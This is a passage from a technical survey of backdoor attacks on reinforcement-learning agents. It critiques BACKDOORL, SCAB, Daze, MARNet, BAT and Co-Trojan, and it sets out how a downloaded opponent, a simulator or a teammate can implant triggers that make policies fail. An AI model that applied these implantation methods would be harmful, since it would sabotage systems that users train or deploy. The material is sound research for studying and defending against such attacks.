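Yu and colleagues ran BACKDOORL in three of the contests to test their own defence, and got results close to the original ones. When the trigger was present, the victim's win rate fell from 48.7% to 18.3% in You Shall Not Pass, from 33.0% to 15.9% in Sumo and from 49.9% to 18.8% in the ant race. They did not include the humanoid race, so their results don't help explain its ties.

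Guo and colleagues had more trouble with the method. They built 50 backdoored agents, each with different trigger actions, for each type of agent and contest. The method failed in an ant version of Sumo, which was not among the original four contests. Even after dozens of attempts, the victims mostly stood still, and the matches were long and often tied. Wang and colleagues told them that ants are so stable that both can stay in place for the whole match.

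In the humanoid version of Sumo, the victims failed when they saw the trigger, but other unusual movements, including those of an untrained opponent, were also likely to make them fail. Guo and colleagues suspect that the victims had fitted too closely to the behaviour of normal opponents to preserve their clean performance. If so, they had learned to lose whenever an opponent looked unfamiliar, rather than in response to a specific trigger. Such a backdoor is easy to activate by accident, and a user who tried a few odd opponents might discover it.

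Liu and colleagues (ICML 2026) retested BACKDOORL in the Atari game Boxing as a baseline for their own attack, which needs no control over the victim's training. The victim was an LSTM trained with PPO, and the trigger and the implanted response were both four no-ops. Only 3% of the recorded games involved the backdoor. BACKDOORL had a trigger success rate of 93.6%, compared with 91.3% for their own attack, and the victim's return fell by a similar amount under both.

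The retest confirms that an attacker can use cloning to implant a response to an opponent's behaviour, and with far less poisoned data than in the ant race. But the task was easier, because the network had to copy only four no-ops (pressing nothing), whereas an ant has to control eight joints for more than 200 steps to lose a race. The retest therefore doesn't cover the most distinctive part of BACKDOORL, a brief trigger that makes the victim lose a whole match.

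### The missing control

The benign baseline in BACKDOORL comes from matches between two normal agents. Wang and colleagues report no matches in which an opponent showed the trigger to a clean policy, so some of the damage could come from the opponent's pause itself rather than the backdoor.

Let W(π, o) be the win rate of policy π against opponent o. Let π be a clean policy and π′ the backdoored one, and let n be a normal opponent and t one that shows the trigger. The part of the damage that the backdoor causes is

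[W(π′, n) − W(π′, t)] − [W(π, n) − W(π, t)]

The second bracket is the trigger's effect on an untampered policy, which must be close to zero by the definition of a backdoor. The published results include every term except W(π, t). If a pausing opponent is easier to beat, the second bracket is negative and the reported drops understate the backdoor's effect, but if the pause makes any policy play worse, they overstate it.

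Clean policies in these contests sometimes lose to opponents that barely compete, such as the fallen opponent that Gleave and colleagues trained for You Shall Not Pass. In Sumo, where falling over means losing, their trained opponent kneels in the centre of the ring. One clean victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of matches, and the kneeling opponent won 62% and 45% of its matches against two others.

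Those opponents had trained to exploit their victims, however, and motionless opponents almost never won in either contest. Gleave and colleagues did not test an opponent that pauses and then returns to normal play, as the one in BACKDOORL does.

An experiment in *Plan2Cleanse*, in the humanoid version of Run to Goal, comes closest to the missing control. Against an opponent that showed triggers, a clean policy won 47.0% of its races and a backdoored one won 34.7%. The clean policy's win rate is close to the 47.4% that Wang and colleagues measured between two normal agents, so the triggers apparently didn't harm it. But the backdoored policy won far more often than the 9.9% in the original experiment. Either this backdoor was weaker or the opponent showed the trigger differently, so the result isn't an exact control for the original experiment.

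Guo and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. They trained opponents to find moves that would make clean humanoids fall, and kept the opponent still for 50 steps after each attempt. They found no such moves, which suggests that a pause of that length does not make a clean humanoid fall, though the humanoid could still fail to win. Their test on ants does not show whether stillness causes harm, because they set its threshold from matches against a motionless opponent, so any such harm would have counted as normal.

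The control matters more in some contests than in others. The trigger raised the victim's loss rate by 33 percentage points in You Shall Not Pass and 29 in the ant race, even though the opponent stood still for part of the match. A clean policy seems unlikely to do that much worse under the same conditions, so the backdoor very probably caused most of the increase.

The Sumo result is less clear. The victim's losses rose by only 4.7 points and its ties by 12.5, and the rules count a match without contact as a tie, so an opponent that pauses for part of the match could cause extra ties against a clean wrestler too. Another 1,000 matches between a clean wrestler and an opponent that pauses would show how many ties the pause causes without a backdoor.

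## Implanting a backdoor by playing against a policy while it learns

In BACKDOORL, the attacker trains the victim's policy. A developer who trains the policy in-house avoids that danger but still needs an opponent for it to play against. Strong opponents are expensive to train, so developers often download one. Liu and colleagues showed that a downloaded opponent can implant a backdoor in the policy just by how it plays. They call this the Supply-Chain Backdoor attack, or SCAB.

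The attacker controls only the opponent's legal moves, but can use them to influence the victim's rewards indirectly. In a zero-sum game, the opponent can let the victim score by losing on purpose. SCAB uses this to reward the victim for one particular response to one particular movement by the opponent.

### An opponent with four states

SCAB's opponent contains two policies. One plays to win and is the competent opponent that the user expected to get. The other loses on purpose, which is harder than it sounds. A beginner may fail to score even against a player that stands still, and the victim is a beginner for much of its training. The losing policy therefore needs to give points away to a victim that plays badly. Liu and colleagues train it with a max-min objective, which in outline is

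max(π_lose) min(π_v) E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the victim's reward. The inner minimum picks the victim policy π_v that would collect the least, and the outer maximum picks the losing policy that gives even this victim as much as possible. In effect, the losing policy practises against a player that is also trying to lose. The losing policy in BACKDOORL had an easier task, because its opponent wanted to win.

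The opponent must also find out whether the victim has responded as the attacker wants. Because the game does not show it the victim's actions, a detector infers the victim's last action. In Pong this is usually simple, since a paddle that is higher than it was a moment ago has moved up. But a paddle at the top edge of the screen, for example, stays where it is whether the victim chose to move up or do nothing, so a detector that relies on the picture alone would sometimes reward the wrong response or miss the right one.

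A small program connects these parts by switching between four states:

1. **Winning.** The opponent plays normally and occasionally moves on to the next state.
2. **Triggering.** It performs the trigger, by default four no-ops in a row.
3. **Observing.** The detector follows the victim's next actions, and the program compares them with the response that the attacker wants.
4. **Rewarding.** If the response matches, the losing policy takes over and the victim collects points. If it doesn't match, the opponent goes back to normal play and concedes nothing.

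The attacker sets the poisoning rate by deciding how often the opponent leaves the Winning state. In the main experiments, the attack affected 3% of the victim's training data.

### Why conceding points teaches the response

The effect on the victim follows from its Q-values. Suppose that the opponent has just shown the trigger in state s and that the implanted response is a single action b*. Let V_lose be the total reward the victim can expect from the next step onwards if the opponent now loses on purpose, and V_win the same total if the opponent keeps playing to win. Leaving aside small differences in the next state, the values are

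Q(s, b*) = r(s, b*) + γ V_lose

Q(s, b) = r(s, b) + γ V_win for every other action b

so the victim does best to choose b* whenever

γ (V_lose − V_win) > r(s, b) − r(s, b*)

The left side is the reward the opponent gives the victim for the response, and the right side is what the victim immediately loses by making it. In Pong, the victim loses little by standing still for a moment unless the ball is close, so the reward need not be large. Because the opponent rewards b* only after showing the trigger, the victim has no reason to choose it over a better move at other times, and the response becomes tied to the trigger.

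When the response consists of several actions, the victim receives the reward only after the last one. Discounting hardly matters over such a short delay, since 0.99⁴ is about 0.96. The bigger obstacle is that the victim must produce the whole sequence by chance before it can receive any reward for it. A victim that picked among three moves at random would play four no-ops in a row once in 81 attempts on average. Each success makes the sequence more likely, but a policy that settles into good play early may rarely produce it. BACKDOORL avoids this problem because its network learns to copy recorded examples of the response.

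During training, responding to the trigger is the victim's best play against this opponent, so a better learning algorithm would only learn the response faster. The harm comes later, when the policy is frozen and an opponent shows the trigger but keeps playing to win. The victim still gives the response, but no longer gets the reward it earned in training.

In *Adversarial Cheap Talk*, Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022) studied an earlier attack with similarly little access, in which the adversary can only append messages to the victim's observations and has no influence on the game or its rewards. They proved that such messages cannot affect a learner that stores its policy in a table with a separate entry for every state, as long as the entries start out the same for every message. The attack works only by interfering with how a neural network generalises from one state to another. It let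 the adversary control the victim after training, for example by steering a simulated robot arm to a point the adversary chose. But finding suitable messages required training many victims, more than eight million in a simple pole-balancing task. SCAB, by contrast, gives the victim real rewards, so a table-based learner that could record the trigger would learn the response too.

The extra reward that an opponent can give by throwing a point also shrinks as the victim improves. The clean Pong player's average return was 18.9 in games played to 21 points, so it won roughly ten of every eleven points. Counting a lost point as −1, it gained an average of 0.82 per point played, and an opponent that throws a point raises this only to 1. In Boxing, each punch that lands scores a point, so a boxer that lets itself be hit can concede many points in a short time, whereas a Pong point comes only at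 the end of a rally. This may partly explain why LSTM victims trained with PPO obeyed the trigger about twice as often in Boxing as in Pong.

### What an opponent's play can force

An attacker who can write to the victim's rewards can make any behaviour optimal by paying enough for it. An opponent can pay only what the rules of the game allow. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this limit. Their attacker controls the victim's peer during training and wants the victim to adopt a chosen target policy, while changing the peer's usual behaviour as little as possible. The attacker looks for a peer policy π₁ that minimises

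Cost(π₁, π₁⁰)

where π₁⁰ is the peer's default policy, on the condition that every victim policy within ε of the best return agrees with the target in the states that the victim visits.

They give a small game to show that the condition sometimes has no solution. The peer chooses a or b. The victim chooses a, b or a no-op, and receives 1 for matching the peer, r for the no-op and 0 otherwise, with r between 0 and 1. The attacker wants the victim to choose the no-op. If the peer plays a with probability p, the victim's three choices are worth p, 1 − p and r. The no-op therefore wins by a margin of ε only if

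r ≥ max(p, 1 − p) + ε

The right side is smallest at p = 0.5, where the peer is least predictable, so the attack can succeed only if r is at least 0.5 + ε. With r = 0.7 and ε = 0.05, any p from 0.35 to 0.65 works, but with r = 0.1 no value of p works. An attacker who controlled the rewards could raise r to 1 + ε.

SCAB gets around this limit because its opponent moves again after detecting the response. Suppose the same game lasts two rounds and the peer plays at random in the first. If the victim chooses the no-op, the peer plays a in the second round, which the victim can match with certainty. If the victim chooses anything else, the peer plays at random again. With r = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the no-op is now worth 0.1 + 0.99 = 1.09 and trying to match is worth 0.5 + 0.495 = 0.995, so the no-op is the best first move even though the rewards haven't changed. The peer has to remember what the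 victim did, and SCAB's four states provide that memory.

Mohammadi and colleagues also proved that deciding whether any peer policy can force a given target is NP-hard, so no efficient procedure can answer the question for every game unless P equals NP. The proof converts Boolean 3-SAT, a standard logic problem, into a game of this kind. The result concerns the worst case and does not imply that attacks usually fail. Attackers can also try the attack on their own copy of the game, so they don't need a general procedure. The problem is easy in some special cases, though Pong and Boxing are not among them. One such case is a game where the peer's actions affect the victim's rewards but not what happens next, and the victim can reach every state whatever the peer does.

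In their experiments, the attacker used no trigger and tried to teach the victim a complete target policy. In one, the victim manages a warehouse, and the attacker controls customer demand to teach it to restock to exactly seven items whenever it has fewer. A search that changed the attacker's policy in small steps found attacks with a lower cost than the simple alternatives did. The cost rose when the victim learned less exactly and when the attacker controlled the peer only part of the time, until in some settings the search found no solution.

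SCAB can work with 3% of the data partly because its target policy differs from normal play only in the few steps after a trigger, and the opponent can play normally the rest of the time.

### Choosing when to show the trigger

In the main tests, the trigger makes the victim take only four no-ops, which are harmless when the ball is at the far end of the court but may lose a point when it is close. Liu and colleagues therefore train a small network to decide when the opponent should begin the trigger, so that the attack does as much damage as possible once the victim is in use.

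The network's training objective includes a penalty that discourages it from triggering too often. In its simplest form, such an objective is

Σₜ γᵗ (uₜ − λ cₜ)

where uₜ is the attacker's own reward, cₜ is 1 on steps that the opponent spends on the trigger and 0 otherwise, and λ sets the price. Constant triggering would make the opponent conspicuous and also idle, since it cannot defend itself during four no-ops. A higher λ makes the network save the trigger for moments when the victim's lapse is worth more than the opponent's own pause.

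### Results with 3% of the training data

Liu and colleagues tested SCAB in Pong, Surround and Boxing. They trained victims with PPO and with DQN, which learns Q-values with a neural network, and gave each victim either a convolutional network (CNN) or an LSTM. They measured results over 1,000 episodes.

Of the twelve combinations, the attack worked best on Boxing with PPO and an LSTM, where the trigger success rate was 91.3%. The victim's average return fell 84%, from 82.6 without triggers to 13.1 when triggers filled 30% of the opponent's time steps. With a CNN, the trigger success rate was only 35.0%.

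The "over 90%" figure is therefore a peak. Liu and colleagues use that word in the abstract of the ICML version, but their summary for lay readers omits it and presents 90% activation and an 80% loss of performance as the general outcome. The backdoor is much less reliable in policies with a CNN, although an attacker who can repeat the trigger many times in a match may not need it to be reliable.

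The victim loses 84% of its return in Boxing, a large drop compared with the time it spends on the response. If triggers take up 30% of the steps and 91.3% of them produce an equally long response, the victim stands idle for about 27% of the match. Either the rest of the match must also go worse, or the idle moments must be especially damaging. The second explanation is to be expected from a network that chooses when to trigger the response.

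Even so, a return of 13.1 means that the victim still scored more points than it conceded. The same was true in the Surround test described earlier, where the victim's return stayed just above zero. On average, the attack reduced the victim's advantage in these two tests but did not give the attacker one. Somebody betting against the victim would therefore need a stronger opponent as well as a backdoor. The attack is more useful to somebody who only wants the victim to do badly.

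A spectator may also notice an opponent that stands still for 30% of a match, because the pauses are frequent even though each lasts only four steps.

### The cost in normal play

In Pong with a CNN, SCAB lowers the victim's clean performance:

| Share of training data affected | Victim's return without the trigger | Rough equivalent in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 18.9 | 21–2 |
| 3% | 15.3 | 21–6 |
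| 5% | 12.2 | 21–9 |

The last column assumes that the victim wins every game. The return is 19% lower than the clean policy's at a poisoning rate of 3% and 35% lower at 5%. Results vary between Atari training runs, but the larger drop at 5% makes it unlikely that chance explains all of the decline.

Lost practice alone would hardly do so much damage, since at least 95% of the training data is normal. The victim probably applies some of what it learned from the poisoned data to ordinary play, by pausing in situations that merely resemble a trigger or by relying on points that only a deliberately bad opponent would give away. The low trigger success rate in this setting suggests that the CNN recognises the trigger imperfectly, which would make it prone to both errors.

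The user may not notice a problem, because a Pong player that wins 21–6 looks competent and the user has no clean policy trained against the same opponent to compare it with. They could get a comparison by training a second policy against an opponent from another source, but they would have to do the work twice. An attacker could also lower the poisoning rate, though this would presumably make the backdoor less reliable.

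Liu and colleagues ran the control that BACKDOORL lacked. In their test described earlier, a clean Pong player did no worse against an opponent that showed the trigger. The second bracket of the missing-control formula is 18.9 − 19.4 = −0.5 here, so the opponent's pauses do not explain a fall in a backdoored Pong player's return.

This answers the objection about the opponent's pause but doesn't affect the loss in normal play. A backdoored Pong player loses 3.6 points of return even when nobody triggers the backdoor, and triggering it lowers the return further.

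### More players and shared rewards

SCAB's way of rewarding the victim depends on having two players with opposed interests. Liu and colleagues extended the attack to a four-player game and to cooperative play, and both settings change what the attacker's agent has to do. With four players, a deliberate loss may benefit another player and leave the victim with nothing.

In cooperative play the players share the reward, and a teammate that already does its best has nothing extra to give. Here the attacker's agent punishes the absence of the response. It shows the trigger, and if the victim fails to respond as intended, it plays badly and lowers the reward for both. If the victim does respond, the agent goes on cooperating. In the notation used above, the victim learns the response when

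γ (V_help − V_spoil) > r(s, b) − r(s, b*)

where V_help and V_spoil are the rewards the victim can expect while its teammate cooperates and while it plays badly. Only the difference between the two futures matters, so withholding help teaches as well as paying a bonus does.

Punishment has a practical advantage for the attacker because it is needed less often as the victim learns. An opponent that rewards the response has to keep rewarding it throughout training, or the victim will learn that the response no longer earns anything. A teammate that punishes refusals has fewer of them to punish over time, so its bad play becomes rare in the later part of the training record. But the punishment is only as strong as the team's dependence on that teammate. In a team of eight where seven can manage alone, one member playing badly has little effect.

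Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, developed an attack on the same principle, called Daze, for an attacker who supplies the simulator. Many robotics simulators only receive actions and return the next state, and the user's own code calculates the reward. The attacker can then neither change the reward nor read it. Daze works as follows:

1. On a share β of the training steps, the simulator adds the trigger to the state that it returns.
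2. If the victim takes the target action, the simulator ignores that action and carries out one that the victim would normally have chosen. Obedience therefore costs the victim nothing.
3. If the victim takes any other action, the simulator puts it into a "dazed" state and carries out random actions in place of the victim's own. After each dazed step the state continues with probability p, so a value of 0.9 gives ten such steps on average.

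Rathbun and colleagues rely on random actions being worse than sensible ones in almost any task people train policies for, rather than on knowledge of the particular task. They assume that an optimal policy never acts at random, and prove that any policy that is optimal in the altered simulator takes the target action when the trigger appears and plays normally otherwise.

Daze matched or beat attacks that alter rewards in simulated robot control and Atari games. Rathbun and colleagues also transferred a backdoored policy to a small wheeled robot that had to cross an intersection without hitting another robot. It crossed safely without the trigger but accelerated and crashed when the trigger was present. They describe this as the first reinforcement-learning backdoor shown to work on real robots.

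Daze supports the logic of the cooperative version of SCAB, but a teammate has less power over the victim than the simulator in Daze. The simulator can make results stop depending on the victim's choices, which is a severe punishment in any task, and it can write the trigger into the state the victim receives. A teammate can only do its own part of the task badly, and its trigger has to reach the victim through the ordinary rules of the game.

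### The opponent has to arrive as a program

Liu and colleagues acknowledge a practical limit of SCAB. The opponent needs code that switches between the winning and losing policies, so the attacker has to package that code with the networks. A user who downloads only the network weights and loads them into their own program would never run the switch. A user who accepts the package can read the code, and four named states with a branch for losing on purpose would be hard to justify.

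Wang and colleagues faced the same problem with their hard-coded victim and solved it by cloning its behaviour into one network. An attacker could try the same with SCAB's opponent by recording games in which it triggers the backdoor, observes the victim's response and rewards it, then training a single policy to imitate them. That policy would need a recurrent network or a long enough stack of past frames to keep track of its own recent pause and judge the victim's response from what it observes. It would also have to lose convincingly at the right moments, since a clone that did not clearly separate its winning and losing play would reward the victim for the wrong responses.

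## Backdoors spread over several members of a team

BACKDOORL and SCAB each put a backdoor into a single policy. A team has several policies, or one network that several agents run, so an attacker has more places to hide a backdoor and more ways to trigger it. MARNet teaches every agent to sabotage its own work. Chen, Qiu and Zhang train a whole team to fail when one member gives a signal. Co-Trojan divides a backdoor among several agents that pool what they learn, so no single agent holds all of it.

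### Teaching each agent its worst action

Chen, Zheng and Gong published MARNet in 2022, and it appeared in the 2023 volume of *IEEE Transactions on Dependable and Secure Computing*. (Its first author is not the Chen of Chen, Qiu and Zhang.) Fang and colleagues describe two kinds of trigger in it, a pattern that never occurs in normal play and an in-distribution trigger, which consists only of observations that also occur normally. The attack works as follows:

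1. During training, the attacker changes the environment so that the trigger appears in it.
2. Each agent that observes the change takes the worst action available to it, as judged by an expert model that the attacker trained beforehand.
3. The attacker alters the team reward to favour these actions, so that the training algorithm reinforces them.

TrojDRL's stronger attack rewards one fixed target action, which may do little harm in a given situation. MARNet's expert chooses a harmful action for each situation. If the expert is a VDN or QMIX network, this is also cheap to compute. Both algorithms ensure that the team's estimated value never falls when one agent's value rises, so the lowest team value comes from giving each agent its own lowest-valued action:

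min Qₜₒₜ(h, a) is reached at aᵢ = argmin Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) for every agent i

Eight agents with ten actions each have 100 million joint actions, but the expert needs to compare only 80 values.

The trigger affects only the agents that observe it, and the others behave normally. The affected agents respond immediately but only briefly, so an attacker has to show the trigger repeatedly. Fang and colleagues object that poisoning every agent takes a lot of effort and makes the backdoor hard to conceal. This objection matters for a team whose members come from different suppliers, but when all the agents share one network, as they often do, the attacker has only one network to poison.

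Chen and colleagues add the objection that applies to image patches, since MARNet's attacker also has to edit what the agents observe.

### When teammates miss the signal

Chen and colleagues therefore have one team member give the signal through its own actions. They describe their attack, BAT, as the first in which one agent triggers a backdoor in its teammates.

Teammates with partial observation may miss the signal, which weakens the attack and also damages the training. Suppose that a teammate has one decision left, and that action a earns r(a) in a normal game and −r(a) after a trigger. If the teammate's observations are the same in both cases and a share q of the training examples comes from triggered games, the value it learns is

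Q(a) = (1 − q) r(a) − q r(a) = (1 − 2q) r(a)

If q is below one half, the teammate keeps playing well and never learns the backdoor, and if q is above one half, it plays badly all the time. At exactly one half, every action has value zero and the teammate learns nothing. BAT's training alternates equal batches of normal and triggered games, so a signal that nobody notices would lead to roughly the result at one half.

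The attacker can avoid the conflict by giving the signal only when it changes what the teammates observe. A direct way to find such moments is to try each step twice, with and without the trigger, and compare the teammates' next observations. Chen and colleagues rejected this because it requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, and because it misses effects that appear several steps later. They needed a score they could compute from complete games.

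### Random network distillation

They took the score from research on exploration, where it encourages an agent to visit unfamiliar states. The method, random network distillation, uses two networks that each turn an observation o into a list of 64 numbers. The first network, Ē, has random weights that never change. The second, E, trains to reproduce the first one's output, but only on observations from normal games. The score is the distance between the two outputs:

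score(o) = ‖E(o) − Ē(o)‖₂

The second network learns to match the first network's output on observations from normal games. On an observation unlike any of these, its output tends to differ more from the first network's, and the score is higher.

The fixed network contains no useful information about the game and only supplies an arbitrary target that the other network can't predict without training. In BAT, the fixed network is a single linear layer, while the trained one has three layers. Such a simple target may be a weakness, because a network that learns a linear function well could also reproduce it on unfamiliar observations, and the score would then barely distinguish them from familiar ones.

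The score is also computed separately for each observation, so a trigger like the one in BLAST, where every observation is ordinary and only the order is unusual, would score as normal play. BAT therefore searches for signals that make individual observations look strange. A defender with clean games to train on could compute the same score, although the differences that Chen and colleagues measured were small.

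### Learning when to give the signal

A separate network, the trigger policy, decides at each step whether the attacker's agent should give the signal. Let dₜ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let the team have N members, of which the attacker's agent is number i. The reward for this decision is

rₜ = (1 / (N − 1)) Σₖ≠ᵢ score(oₖ,ₜ₊₁) − α dₜ

The first term is the average score of the teammates' observations one step later, because a decision can't affect what they observe in the same step. The second is a penalty for a signal. Chen and colleagues set α to the average score over the sampled games and train the network to maximise the discounted sum of these rewards over the whole game.

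A signal therefore gives a net gain only if it raises future scores by a total of more than one step's average score. If it raises every later score by 5% of the average, then with their discount factor of 0.99, the net gain begins after about 23 steps. An early signal leaves more steps for the gain to accumulate, which favors triggering early in a battle.

In BAT, training also determines what the trigger looks like. The attacker's agent has an extra binary input, and the trigger is whatever the agent does when that input is 1, so neither the attacker nor the user needs to know the actions beforehand. In BACKDOORL, the attacker chooses the movement in advance, such as standing still.

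The input is 1 only when the trigger policy chooses to give the signal and an external one-bit signal y allows it. Without y, the team would fail in every game and the user would never deploy it. The attacker can send the bit by radio or a similar channel, or build a timer into the agent. Chen and colleagues point out that BACKDOORL also needs such a bit, to control when the opponent may show the trigger.

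This design has a practical drawback much like SCAB's. The agent has an extra input and a second network that no honest teammate has, and a user who compared the members' programs would notice both. The attack therefore depends on the assumption that the attacker contributes or controls this one agent.

### Reversing the reward

The team first learns to play well on normal games only, while the second network in the scoring pair learns what normal observations look like. After that, y is 0 or 1 with equal probability in each game. When a game contains a trigger, the attacker flips the sign of every reward after it, and QMIX trains the whole team on the altered rewards.

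The normal period lasted between 4 and 8 million time steps on most maps. For the smallest map, Chen and colleagues state 1 million, but they also describe the period as the first half of a 20-million-step run and plot the triggers from 10 million onwards, so the stated figure is probably a misprint.

In SMAC, the team earns points for damaging enemies, destroying them and winning. Reversing the reward turns each of these into a penalty, so the best response to a trigger is to do no damage. The team gains nothing by losing quickly, unlike the policies in BACKDOORL, which are penalized for every step until they fail. The team can lose without dying, because SMAC counts a battle as lost when time runs out with both sides alive.

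### Tests on StarCraft

Chen and colleagues tested BAT with five random seeds in each of five scenarios. Two scenarios used teams of identical units, with three agents on the map 3s_vs_3z and eight on 8m. The other three used the map MMM, where the team has seven marines, two marauders and one medivac (a unit that heals others). The attacker controlled a marauder in one scenario, a marine in another and the medivac in the third.

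They compared BAT with two older methods they had adapted to teams. In INTENT, which Yang, Iyer and colleagues published in 2019, the attacker's agent gives the signal once at a random time, and later rewards change sign. In their adapted version of BACKDOORL, the agent performs a fixed run of 5 or 10 trigger actions, and half of the training games contain the trigger.

In four of the five scenarios, BAT kept a high win rate in normal games while its failure rate in triggered games rose. The number of signals per game fell during training. The BACKDOORL teams also won normal games but didn't fail reliably when triggered. They failed more often with 10 trigger actions than with 5, which fits the explanation that teammates weren't observing enough of the signal.

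The results for INTENT varied widely between runs. Chen and colleagues blame this on signals that teammates can't see, which set the normal and reversed rewards against each other. They add that INTENT uses more poisoned games as the team's normal play improves. But the rule they print for choosing a poisoned game is

rand(0, 1) > 0.5 − (Pₜ − P꜀)

where Pₜ is the success rate of the attack and P꜀ that of normal play. This gives a probability of 0.5 + Pₜ − P꜀, which falls as normal play improves. For a team that wins every normal game and never responds to the trigger, the rule chooses no poisoned games at all. It also adds more of them as the attack succeeds, which could make training unstable whatever the teammates observe. Either the formula or the explanation is wrong, so the comparison with INTENT is weak evidence for BAT's way of timing the signal.

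The comparison with random scores has a similar problem. Chen and colleagues replaced the score with random numbers between 0 and 1, and performance varied widely in both normal and triggered games. They conclude that the trigger policy learns from the score when a signal will have an effect. But a random score doesn't depend on the signal, and the signal still carries a penalty of α, so the best trigger policy is never to signal. The test therefore removes the incentive to signal along with the information about timing. A fairer control would give the same number of signals as BAT at random moments.

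BAT did no better than BACKDOORL when the attacker controlled a marine on the mixed map. The average score in triggered games was about the same as in normal games, so the marine had hardly any effect on what its teammates observed. The BACKDOORL teams also gained little there from using 10 trigger actions instead of 5. Chen and colleagues conclude that an attacker should choose a unit type with more influence on the team.

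The unit type can't be the whole explanation, because BAT worked on 8m, where the team is eight marines with equal roles. On the mixed map, seven of the ten units are interchangeable marines, and a marine's teammates may depend more on the medivac and the marauders than on it.

### How much of the harm comes from the teammates

Chen and colleagues also ran a test that separates the two sources of harm. They compared a fully clean team, a mixed team in which only the attacker's agent was backdoored, and a fully backdoored team. In 128 triggered games for each setting, the average returns were:

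| Scenario | Clean team | Only the attacker's agent backdoored | Whole team backdoored | Share of the loss that occurs with clean teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3s_vs_3z | 18.71 | 6.88 | 0.05 | 63% |
| 8m | 18.65 | 8.90 | 0.66 | 54% |
| MMM, marauder | 19.20 | 7.21 | 0.77 | 65% |
| MMM, medivac | 19.18 | 12.26 | 1.11 | 38% |

The last column is the drop from the first to the second column of returns, divided by the drop from the first to the third. In three of the four scenarios, more than half of the loss occurred with teammates that nobody had tampered with.

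Chen and colleagues read the table differently, stressing that clean teammates hardly react to the signal and keep trying to win, whereas backdoored teammates stop. The table supports this, since a return close to zero means that the whole team almost stopped doing damage. It also means that the team had done very little damage before the first signal, which suggests that the signal came early in the battle.

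But the test also shows that the signal harms a team even when the attacker's teammates are clean, which the definition of a backdoor rules out. These teams lost 36% to 63% of their return, probably because the attacker's agent was also trained on the reversed rewards and stops helping once it has given the signal. On 8m, one bad member out of eight halved the team's return.

The returns do not show how many of these battles the mixed teams won. SMAC gives points for damage even in a lost battle, so a team with a return of 8.90 may have lost nearly all of them. If so, the attacker's agent alone was already enough to defeat the team, and the backdoor in its teammates only made the defeats worse. Win rates for the mixed teams would show whether this happened. The table also omits the marine on the mixed map, the one scenario in which BAT had no advantage.

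In normal games, the fully backdoored teams scored within 0.35 points of the clean ones. The three settings on 8m have the same return and standard deviation, 19.1 ± 2.38. Three different teams are unlikely to produce identical results, so these entries may be a copying error. The close match on the other maps still supports the claim that the backdoor does little harm to clean performance.

### One backdoored agent or a backdoored team

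Fang and colleagues later listed BAT among the attacks that poison a single agent, describing it as affecting the team "by targeting just one backdoor agent". The algorithm doesn't support this classification. Only one agent carries the trigger policy and gives the signal, but QMIX trains every member on the reversed rewards. The mixed team in the table shows what remains of the attack when the teammates are clean.

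If only one agent had the backdoor, replacing that agent would remove it. In BAT, the teammates would still have learned to fail, and another agent that produced similar observations might trigger the failure. Nobody tested the backdoored teammates with a new partner, so it is unknown whether an ordinary replacement could trigger it by accident.

The journal version of the attack, *Action-Perturbation Backdoor Attacks on Partially Observable Multiagent Systems* (Chen, Qiu and Zhang, 2026), keeps the scoring method and the trigger policy and adds a study of defences. The term "action-perturbation" in the new title refers to how the attack differs from MARNet.

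### A backdoor divided among agents that share policies

Co-Trojan applies to a different kind of group. Its agents needn't play together at all. Each trains in its own copy of an environment, and they regularly combine what they have learned by averaging their policies:

π(a | s) = (1/N) Σᵢ πᵢ(a | s)

One form of decentralised reinforcement learning lets several parties learn faster without handing over their data, but none of them can easily check what the others contribute. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (Gao, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that exploits this. Several malicious participants each put a fragment of a backdoor into their own policy, and an honest agent assembles the whole backdoor when it averages their policies.

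A maze example introduces the idea. One attacker could train in a maze where an obstacle blocks the shortest path, then share a policy that avoids that path, but this policy differs visibly from an honest one. Two attackers instead each train with half of the obstacle, which leaves the path partly open, so their policies look more normal. The agent that learns from both avoids the path, although its own maze has no obstacle.

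The example shows how fragments can add up, but it is closer to ordinary poisoning, in which false experience makes a policy worse in general. It isn't a backdoor as defined here because the honest agent always takes the longer route, with no trigger.

The formal version does have a trigger. Its construction relies on the fact that normal play leaves some directions in the space of observations almost unused:

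1. Collect the states that a good policy visits, and compute the directions in which they vary most and least (the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix).
2. Call the directions with the most variation the safe subspace E. The remaining directions form E⊥.
3. Build the trigger f as a change to the observation that lies entirely in E⊥, so that it doesn't interfere with normal play.
4. Divide the directions of E⊥ into N groups and give each attacker a local trigger fᵢ within one group. The whole trigger is their average, f = (1/N) Σᵢ fᵢ.

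The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding f to the victim's observation, like the patch in TrojDRL, and not through any agent's behaviour. The attackers cooperate during training, and once an honest agent has the backdoor, they don't need to be near it.

### The theorem and what its bound allows

Gao and colleagues call theirs the first provable cooperative backdoor attack in this setting. Their theorem states that for any backdoor policy the attackers choose, there is a way of dividing the trigger so that the averaged policy closely approximates the chosen one. It rests on three assumptions:

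- **Bounded normal play.** The states that the good policy visits extend only a limited distance into E⊥, and their distribution has thin tails.
- **Bounded triggers.** The trigger lies in E⊥, and the average size of a triggered observation, ‖s + f‖₂, is at most B.
- **Smoothness.** The policy changes gradually with its input, so that ‖π(s) − π(s′)‖₁ ≤ L ‖s − s′‖₂ for some constant L.

The argument also takes for granted that repeated sharing brings all the agents to the same policy π. The difference between the intended behaviour and the assembled behaviour is then

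‖π(s + f) − (1/N) Σᵢ π(s + fᵢ)‖ ≤ (L/N) Σᵢ ‖f − fᵢ‖ ≤ 2LB

The first step follows from smoothness. The second holds because f and each fᵢ lead to observations no larger than B, so they can't differ by more than 2B.

The bound is too loose to show that the attack works. The probabilities that two policies output can never differ by more than 2 in this measure, so the bound adds no constraint when LB is 1 or more.

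A small LB doesn't help either, because a policy with no backdoor passes the same test. Suppose that the attackers did nothing and every fᵢ is zero. If normal observations are also no larger than B, then

‖π(s + f) − π(s)‖ ≤ L ‖f‖ ≤ 2LB

The left side now compares the intended response to the trigger with ordinary play. The inequality meant to show a successful attack also holds when the attack fails completely. If LB is small enough to make the bound meaningful, smoothness prevents the trigger from changing the policy much.

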